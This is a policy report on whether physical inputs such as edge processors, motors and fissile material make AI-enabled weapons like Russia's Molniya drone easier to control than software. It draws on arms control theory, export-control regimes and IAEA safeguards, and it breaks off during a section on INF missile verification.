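# Whether physical inputs make AI-enabled weapons easier to control than software-based systems

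## What an AI-enabled weapon is made of and why its inputs might matter

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon or targeting system in which a trained AI model performs a task that affects the use of force, such as navigation, target recognition or target selection. The term is broader than "autonomous weapon", which means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. If a soldier steers a drone towards a tank and machine vision keeps it on course after the radio link fails, the drone is AI-enabled but not autonomous, because a person chose the tank. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million that it built that year, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

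Governments have long tried to limit some weapons by limiting what goes into them. Nuclear arms control is the best-known case. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh and count them. AI-enabled weapons also need physical inputs, meaning materials, components or machines, such as chips, motors and magnets. But one part of such a weapon, often the part that worries people most, is a computer file. Specialists disagree about whether AI-enabled weapons depend on any physical input comparable to uranium or plutonium.

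### The parts of a small attack drone

Russia's Molniya drone is a useful example because it is so simple. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, its makers build the airframe from foam and plywood and fit it with commercial electronics, and the first version reportedly cost about $300. It carries a few kilograms of payload for 30 to 40 kilometres.

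Its terminal guidance steers it automatically in the last stretch of flight. The operator watches the video feed and locks on to a target. The onboard computer then picks out a moving, high-contrast object in the camera image and corrects the flight path to keep heading for it. The attack continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. In this basic version, the software tracks contrast and motion without classifying the object, so it can follow a tractor as well as a tank.

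A drone of this sort has eight main parts.

| Part | Object or file | Does a hand-flown attack drone need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Object | Yes |
| Motors | Object | Yes |
| Battery | Object | Yes |
| Camera | Object | Yes |
| Radio | Object | Yes, though a drone that finds its own target can fly without one |
| Explosive | Object | Yes |
| Edge processor | Object | No |
| Trained model | File | No |

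The parts in the last two rows make the drone AI-enabled. An edge processor is a small chip or board that runs an AI model on the weapon itself rather than in a data centre. Ukrainian firms sell it as part of a module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that fits many kinds of drone. One module described by CSIS, from a company called The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and sits between the rails that normally hold the front camera. After the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that navigation without GPS, homing and target locking can all run without significant processing power, memory or cloud access when the model has one narrow task.

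A trained model consists of a set of numbers, called model weights, and the code that uses them. Training produces these numbers by running labelled examples through the model many times. Using the finished model is called inference, and for the largest models it takes far less computation per task than training did. The models used in drones are small. Russia's V2U, a more advanced attack drone, reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available network for detecting objects in images.

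Training happens before the flight and away from the drone. A Ukrainian company called ZIR trained its target-recognition model on open-source data. Others train theirs in a protected environment run by Ukraine's defence ministry, where a manufacturer can ask for footage matching its own drone's camera and altitude. The ministry has since widened access. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a second facility, the Brave1 Dataroom, which the American firm Palantir helped to create, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Up to twelve British firms may now also train models on Ukrainian combat footage, provided the data stays inside the system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The trained model still has to leave the system before a drone can use it.

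An attack in July 2026 showed how much the file can matter. Drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Investigators examined the wreckage of Molniya drones and found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers but no antennas, according to Meduza's summary (2026) of a New York Times investigation. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the onboard software had then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters saw the minicomputers in two other drones from the campaign, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

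The drone had no antenna, which suggested that nobody was steering it. To learn what it was programmed to find, investigators had to open the file, which they could do only because the Russians had not encrypted it. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), the file held terrain images and software trained to recognise categories of object, including petrol station equipment.

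Other developers protect their software from capture. One Ukrainian guidance module erases its data as soon as it loses power, the technology site Mezha reported, so whoever recovers the wreck gets a circuit board and a camera but no model. CSIS found that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, while encryption considerably slows the copying of software. A well-protected file can therefore be harder to take from a wreck than a motor is to buy. But anyone who has a readable copy of the file can duplicate it for free, whereas each additional motor costs money.

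### Systems without a body

The AI model in a drone can do harm only through the drone's airframe and explosive. Other military AI is not tied to particular hardware. The Pentagon's Maven system, for example, is software that runs on general-purpose computers and helps analysts find possible targets in imagery and other intelligence.

Ukraine's Delta system is similar. It takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day and shows soldiers a map of enemy positions on their phones and tablets. A team called Avengers trains the models that pick out Russian equipment in its drone footage, although CSIS found that people still did most of the classifying and logging. Delta needs servers, phones and tablets, which any large organisation owns. Its heavier video analysis uses so much computing that the team saves it for the hardest footage.

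A cyber tool, meaning a program that breaks into or damages other people's computers, depends even less on physical inputs, since it does its damage on the victim's machines. When the United States wanted to restrict foreign access to two of the most capable general models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, it had no component to withhold, so it controlled the models themselves. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, a government letter required a licence for any transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere.

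*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI in surveillance and targeting, argues that AI systems in general contain no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also hindering ordinary computing. It argues that systems are distinguished by what they have learned, and so proposes controls on training data. This seems right for Delta. It is also right about a drone's processor and code, but an army cannot launch more drones than it has airframes. Only computing capacity and access rights limit how many people can use one copy of a targeting program.

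### Three things people mean by control

Proposals to "control" these systems mix up three activities. Denial means keeping an input away from someone. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Tracing means working out where an item went after its maker sold it.

Arms control agreements rely on denial and verification to different degrees. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, sort them by what they restrict: some block access to the underlying technology, some ban a weapon but leave the technology alone, some cap the number of weapons, and some regulate only use in war. They consider any capability that lies in software hard to verify and suggest three ways around this: intrusive inspections; limits on features visible from outside, such as size, weight and payload; and restrictions on computing hardware,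 the only one of the three that works through an input.

Tracing usually starts from wreckage. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, Ukraine's military intelligence service took apart a V2U and found a Japanese image sensor, a relay from an Irish company and an American processor among Chinese parts. Such a list can show that efforts to deny Russia parts failed, and sometimes how. For instance, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

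The three activities also depend on one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American restrictions on chip exports to China depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user or use. The restrictions themselves provide neither ability. A government can therefore adopt a denial rule and still have no way of knowing whether it works.

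### Export licences and the four supplier groups

Governments usually deny others an input through export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. A company that wants to ship a listed item applies to its own government and names the buyer and the intended use. The lists cover military items and many dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Bromley and Maletta explain in a backgrounder for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that export controls traditionally apply to every destination. Sanctions instead single out a particular country or buyer to change its behaviour.

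A licence rule in one country achieves little if a neighbour sells the same thing freely, so supplier states formed four groups to agree on common lists:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. China and Russia both belong to it.
- The Australia Group dates from 1985 and covers exports that could help someone to make chemical or biological weapons. Australia acts as its informal secretariat.
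- The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987. It covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft capable of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, along with related dual-use items.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use items. Of the four, its subject matter comes closest to a small attack drone and its electronics.

None of the groups is a treaty organisation. Members agree on lists and guidelines by consensus and apply them through national law, and many non-members copy the lists. Any member can block a change, and Russia, which belongs to every group except the Australia Group, has been vetoing additions. The Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, although its discussions of semiconductors and quantum computers contributed to controls that individual states and the European Union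 later adopted on their own. China applied to join the three groups it does not belong to, but the applications stalled.

Export licensing can cover software and data as well as physical parts. Under the main American rules on arms exports, code, training data and model weights can all count as controlled "technical data" if a developer made them specially for a listed weapon, according to Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law firm's guide for defence companies. Giving a foreign engineer access to the code can count as an export even if the engineer works in the United States. These rules are harder to enforce for files than for physical parts, because customs officers can inspect a shipment but can do little about an upload.

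### Four conditions for control through an input

The argument for physical control is that software is easy to copy and hard to see, but it has to run on hardware, which has to be manufactured and shipped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this argument to high-end AI chips and proposes that states treat them like fissile material. It adds that chips have an advantage over raw substances because they can be designed to report their location or lock after tampering.

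*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that Washington is trying to limit military AI software without restricting the software itself, and that hardware controls are "leaky proxies" for the software.

A good deal depends on which input and which weapon one has in mind. Controlling an input controls a weapon to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. Necessity: the weapon cannot work without the input.
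2. Scarcity: suppliers are few, and substitutes are slow to develop.
3. Distinguishability: weapons use of the input can be told apart from civilian use.
4. Function: limiting the input limits the AI function that causes concern, and not only the vehicle that carries it.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can withhold what others need. The drone's edge processor is probably not one. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that a Jetson Orin module, typical of what such weapons use, came out in 2023 on a manufacturing process from 2018, so it does not need the newest chip factories. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone, recovered by Ukrainian soldiers, that ran its machine vision on an Orange Pi 5, a $120 to $150 hobbyist board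 with a Rockchip processor.

In research on past arms control, distinguishability means how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. That research pairs it with integration, or how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. With AI-enabled weapons, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart for the model as well as the board. *Whack-a-Chip* gives the example of a model built to spot illegal fishing boats, which can spot naval vessels equally well.

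An input can be necessary to a weapon without meeting the function condition. A drone can't fly without motors, for example, but suppose that a motor embargo cuts an army from 1,000 attack drones to 200. Ukrainian soldiers and companies told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Some of those companies sell the technology, so the figures are best taken as rough. With hit rates of 15 per cent for hand-flown drones and 75 per cent for guided ones, 200 guided drones would score 150 hits, the same as 1,000 hand-flown ones. The embargo would reduce the number of drones without restricting their AI, and it would give the army a strong reason to put a guidance module on every drone it had left.

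The edge processor is more closely tied to the function, because onboard guidance cannot run without a processor. But the effect of withholding it depends on which function causes concern. Militarnyi lists the same family of Nvidia modules in the Molniya, the V2U, the Shahed-136 drone and an air-launched missile. Such a module can guide a weapon to a target that an operator has already chosen, or it can choose the target, as in the Molniya drones tested over Zaporizhzhia. The difference between these uses lies in the software, so withholding the module to prevent the second would also prevent the first.

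## Which technologies past arms control could reach

A government can withhold a chip or a motor without the buyer's consent, but an arms control agreement needs the consent of the states it limits, and each of them wants evidence that the others comply. Such agreements are surprisingly rare, given that two rivals could both save money by cutting their forces in step, without either falling behind. Armed forces cost the world about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output.

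Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse because inspectors could also learn about their military weaknesses. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing weaknesses that a rival could exploit, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

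### When a deal can hold

In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. The first state can cheat at a cost *k*. Its attempt produces the new weapon with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and let *G* be what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with what it would get if caught. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the deal can hold only if

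[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 2. The watching state then has to detect at least three-quarters of failed attempts.

If a state's satellites and spies can detect cheating often enough to deter it, the two states need no inspections. If they detect only half, inspectors have to make up the difference. But beyond some level of access, the rival would learn so much about the inspected state that it would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. If that point comes at a detection rate of 0.6 and deterrence requires a higher rate, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

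Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for aircraft, although both are physical weapons. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, and the Washington and London naval treaties limited them without inspections. But a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could check what it was doing. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how small its stocks of war material had become.

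Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s for a similar reason, according to Coe and Vaynman. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but a full inspection would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Careful design can sometimes ease the trade-off. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept these at home. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes from such cases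 that a state needs to know exactly what a monitoring tool can collect and what it has collected. A more powerful sensor can make agreement harder because it is also more useful for spying. Proposals to monitor rivals' AI chips face the same difficulty.

### Twenty-four technologies on two scales

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to identify which, using 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons or weapon platforms in the industrial era. It splits these into 29 cases, because some changed over time, and rates each case as high or low on distinguishability and on integration.

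For distinguishability, Vaynman and Volpe look at four attributes:

- Physical properties: whether the military version differs visibly in size, shape or material.
- Development: whether it comes from different designs, equipment and production methods.
- Deployment: whether armed forces base and use it in ways that civilians do not.
- Conversion: how long it would take to turn the civilian version into a weapon.

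Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Pervasiveness is the range of uses a technology has in the armed forces and the economy. Marginal cost matters because cheap technologies spread more easily.

Low distinguishability means a treaty needs closer inspection, and high integration makes close inspection more dangerous. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors would learn where a rival could build military drones in wartime, which would help anyone planning to bomb or sabotage the plants. They might also see designs worth copying.

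| Military and civilian uses | Range of use | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology; chemicals; biotechnology until 1953; long-range rockets until 1970; rifles until 1840; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope; none on the rest |
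| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and drones until 2006 | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology from 1953; space technology from 1970 | One treaty, on biological weapons, with no means of verification |

Restrictions on inspecting conventional weapons were often geographical. Under the Korean armistice, for instance, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

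### Missiles before and after 1970

Long-range rockets are the most useful case, because their rating changed while the same two governments were negotiating over them.

In the early 1960s, warheads and satellites were often carried by the same types of rocket. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States launched early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 American intelligence agencies had identified the main Soviet space facilities. They also reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

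In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Because a space rocket could be converted into a missile, the plan covered space programmes too. Each country would declare its booster factories, announce every launch, let inspectors see the vehicle beforehand and explain what each booster was for. The Soviet Union rejected inspections. It was also behind in missiles, expected to catch up soon and did not want a freeze before then. American officials had private doubts about the plan, because inspections of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal secrets about American warheads.

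By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become more distinct. Missiles stood in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, tended to burn solid fuel and could launch at short notice. Space rockets had grown larger, mostly used liquid fuel and spent days on open launch pads at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, SALT I and SALT II. Each country used its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

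Coe and Vaynman explain the same success differently. They credit better satellites, which let each country watch the other without its help. Vaynman co-wrote both studies, so the difference is partly a change of emphasis by one of the field's main authors. The 1962 report supports the later account, because it shows that the Americans could already find the Soviet launch sites but could not tell what the rockets were for. But a country has to see both a silo and a launch pad to tell them apart, so the satellites and the new designs probably worked together. The two countries were also closer to parity by 1972. Rockets were just as physical in 1964 as in 1972, so their being physical does not explain the change.

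### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because a treaty on technologies with both traits would need inspections that states cannot safely allow.

For drones, the study dates the change to 2006. Until then, nearly all serious drones were military. The American Predator could fly long distances and circle a target for hours, but it depended on forward bases and data links that civilian operators lacked. In 2006 the American aviation regulator issued its first licence for a commercial drone, and by 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Construction firms and farmers began using drones, prices fell, and the same drone could deliver aid or, after a few modifications, munitions. Governments considered new limits but agreed on none. The Missile Technology Control Regime, written with larger aircraft in mind, covered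 only 7 per cent of drone systems by 2012. The study's cases end in 2020, but Russia's Molniya, built with plywood and commercial electronics, clearly belongs with these dual-use drones.

A military cyber weapon and a civilian tool can be the same program. Network administrators and attackers both use a scanner called Nmap to find security holes. Banks and defence companies also pay testers to break into their systems with the latest methods. A ban on the tools would also stop defenders from using them, and inspectors who examined the code would learn a great deal about how a state spies and protects itself. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later took the idea to the United Nations, where the United States opposed it. The agreements that followed cover conduct, such as computer crime and commercial espionage, but do not restrict the tools.

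Military and civilian uses of biotechnology have always been hard to tell apart. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to study a disease uses much the same equipment and methods as one developing a weapon. From the 1970s, genetic engineering also spread through medicine and industry, and companies had discoveries to protect from inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in the "dead zone" of technologies with both of these problems. It has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it in ways that other states struggled to detect.

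### Applying the study to chips and other parts

The study covers complete weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors, enhancements such as guidance packages, or the means of production. It therefore leaves out edge processors, motors and chip factories, which are the inputs someone might hope to control in an AI-enabled weapon.

An online appendix gives quick ratings for some of the excluded technologies. It rates semiconductors, satellite navigation and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. But Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating these technologies as further evidence for the theory. They argue that states have never seriously considered arms control agreements on them and would gain little from mutual restraint. The lack of agreements may therefore have nothing to do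 with inspections.

Their theory is also mainly about what rivals can agree to. American restrictions on chip exports to China don't need Chinese consent, so a severe trade-off does not rule them out. The trade-off becomes an obstacle when officials want to check where the chips went inside China and who uses them.

The ratings are judgements, and a technology's classification can depend heavily on them, as chemicals and modern biotechnology show. Both are rated as little used by armed forces, widely used by industry, and hard to separate into military and civilian uses. Yet chemicals count as a case where agreement is possible, while biotechnology falls into the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe separated the two by asking whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in the debates over each treaty, so the prediction rests partly on the events it is meant to predict.

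The theory's predictions for the middle categories are also hard to prove wrong. It predicts "modest" prospects for controlling technologies that are hard to distinguish but narrowly used, so both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty support it. The contrast between the extremes is more convincing, though it rests on only seven cases.

States accepted inspections of nuclear technology even though a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants are isolated enough for an inspector to learn little about anything else. This seems right, and it means that distinguishability, the third of the four conditions for control through an input, can be relaxed. When a technology's uses look alike, inspectors can sometimes tell them apart, provided that the state can admit them without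 revealing too much else. This seems unlikely to work for a $150 hobbyist board that also guides drones, because inspectors would have to visit far more places and examine the software as well.

The study gives little support to the idea that a physical input makes a weapon controllable. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only cyber weapons consist mainly of software. Drones, motor vehicles, satellites and pathogens are all physical. Drone motors have none of the features that made battleships and uranium plants easy to limit. Battleships were huge, slow to build and unlike merchant ships, and uranium plants were few and isolated.

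Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs of its purpose are in code that states will not want others to inspect. They suggest limiting how states use such systems rather than which ones they possess, but others could then respond only after the harm is done.

### Politics as the rival explanation

Other researchers put more weight on politics. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. Some agreements have an independent body that verifies compliance. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight.

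States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that these conditions held from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism faded.

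The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and the 40 per cent figure is easy to misread. The Washington naval treaty had no inspections because battleships could be counted without them, which weakens Wan and colleagues' claim that the lack of oversight is a political choice. The timing is stronger evidence for it, because nothing about missiles or chemicals changed around the year 2000 that would explain a fall from 17 verified agreements to none.

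Arms control may depend more on uncertainty between rivals than on trust. In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that rivals come to terms when domestic upheaval makes them unsure of each other. A state that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. If a new leader or a scandal shakes that certainty, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. The INF Treaty fits this account. In 1987, American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said, while Soviet advisers were trying to make sense of Reagan, who had been weakened by scandal and a lost midterm election.

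The same governments can limit one weapon and fail to limit another for reasons that politics does not explain. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. The Soviet side wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not work out how to prove that it wasn't one. Relations between the two countries were the same in both sets of talks, so the technology probably made the difference. Technology seems to limit which weapons rivals can bargain over once politics has made them willing to bargain seriously.

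The political outlook for new arms control is poor. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees no obvious source of momentum for new talks, even leaving aside the problem of inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further, doubting that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. The SALT agreements are evidence against the strongest form of that view, because they limited long-range missiles that both superpowers considered critical.

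Wan and colleagues hope that willing states will go ahead without the others. A coalition did this in 2007, when it began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions outside the usual forum, where any state could block a decision. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their current war.

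## Nuclear weapons and the control of fissile material

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study that looks to nuclear inspections for ways to monitor AI chips, Baker (2023) calls acquiring this material the hardest step in making a bomb. Designing and assembling the device are simple by comparison. Plutonium and uranium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

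### Why the material is hard to make

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in mined uranium, or 0.7 per cent, are uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. A country that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting needed to make uranium for weapons. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms and removes 825 of the other forms is left with seven in 175, or 4 per cent, which is fuel for a power station. Removing another 163 leaves seven in 12, or nearly 60 per cent, and removing four more brings the share close to the 90 per cent that weapon designers want.

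Plutonium forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs. To extract it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the intensely radioactive spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, working behind heavy shielding.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counted only about 25 civilian plants in operation worldwide that enriched uranium, separated plutonium or made plutonium fuel. Eighteen of them were enrichment plants, in 11 countries.

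Fissile material meets three of the four conditions for control through an input. It is necessary because nuclear weapons cannot be made without it. It is scarce because few plants can turn uranium ore, which is common, into bomb material. It also meets the function condition more fully than any drone part, since the material itself produces the explosion. Its weak point is distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe's rating reflects, because operators can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material instead. The plants therefore need continued monitoring.

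### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material. The agency's safeguards budget was about $150 million in 2022.

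The process starts with a declaration in which a state lists every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and provides the floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during construction and afterwards. Baker points out that even false declarations are useful, because the state has to keep a detailed lie consistent. Syria, for instance, said a large purchase of the mineral barite was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

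Each facility then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The stock at the start of a period, plus whatever arrived, minus whatever left, should equal the stock at the end. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for".

Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and also at random times. They count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. They make quick checks of many containers to catch someone who has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch someone who has taken a little from many. If a thief has taken a little from ten of a store's 100 cans, inspectors who pick 20 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten.

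Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the video shows that nobody touched a container, the last count is still valid. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to establish the whole inventory again.

These safeguards cover only the places that a state has declared. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, governments agreed on a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997. A state that adopts it also reports related sites, such as mines and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit these sites at 24 hours' notice and can ask to go almost anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces there with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material, a method called environmental sampling. More than half of the states under safeguards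 have adopted the protocol, but the NPT does not require states to do so.

Inspectors still have to know which sites to sample. According to Baker, they find suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and nothing else seems able to replace those tips. The IAEA adds credibility, because few governments would accept one country's intelligence as proof against another. If a state cannot or will not explain an anomaly, the IAEA can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

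### What counting can miss

The IAEA measures its performance in "significant quantities", each the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the amounts and how quickly the agency aims to detect that one is missing.

| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
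|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics think these amounts are two to eight times too high. The agency cannot always detect the loss of even these amounts by counting.

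A reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent would have an annual uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If the plant measured 8 kg less plutonium than its records showed, inspectors could not tell from the figures whether someone had stolen enough for a bomb or the instruments were slightly off.

A loss has to be much bigger than 80 kg before the accounts reveal it reliably. Call the 80 kg error *σ* and treat it as one standard deviation. The IAEA's expert advisers recommended a detection rate of at least 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645*σ*, or 132 kg. For a real loss to cross that line 95 per cent of the time, it has to be larger by the same amount again:

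*E* = 3.29 × *σ* = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for more than 30 bombs. Taking one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 to about 6 per cent. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar threshold, 246 kg, for a plant the size of Japan's Rokkasho. According to SRS Watch (2023), the Japanese power industry has since put Rokkasho's planned output at 6.6 tonnes a year. That output would reduce the error to 66 kg, which is still about eight significant quantities.

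More frequent counts would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so it cannot be done weekly. Operators can estimate the amount of material in the pipes while the plant runs, but less precisely. Seals and cameras partly make up for these limits, though a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks for cameras to watch them all.

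Nuclear plants have lost track of plutonium on this scale. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing that equipment before it could report a figure below 10 kg. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for about eight months before anyone noticed. The accounting staff saw the first sign of trouble, which counts in favour of the method, but they saw it far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

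Commercial secrecy also makes inspections harder. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, cites clauses in the standard safeguards agreement that require the IAEA to avoid "undue interference" in plants and to protect industrial secrets. Brazil had given up its weapons ambitions, but when inspectors arrived at its Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings because Brazil wanted to protect its designs. The two sides reached a compromise later that year.

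These errors are serious at the few large plants that process plutonium in bulk. They matter much less at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

### A radiation test for missiles

Radiation also helped inspectors check missiles. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which had a longer range. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside, so an inspector could not tell which missile a closed launch canister held.

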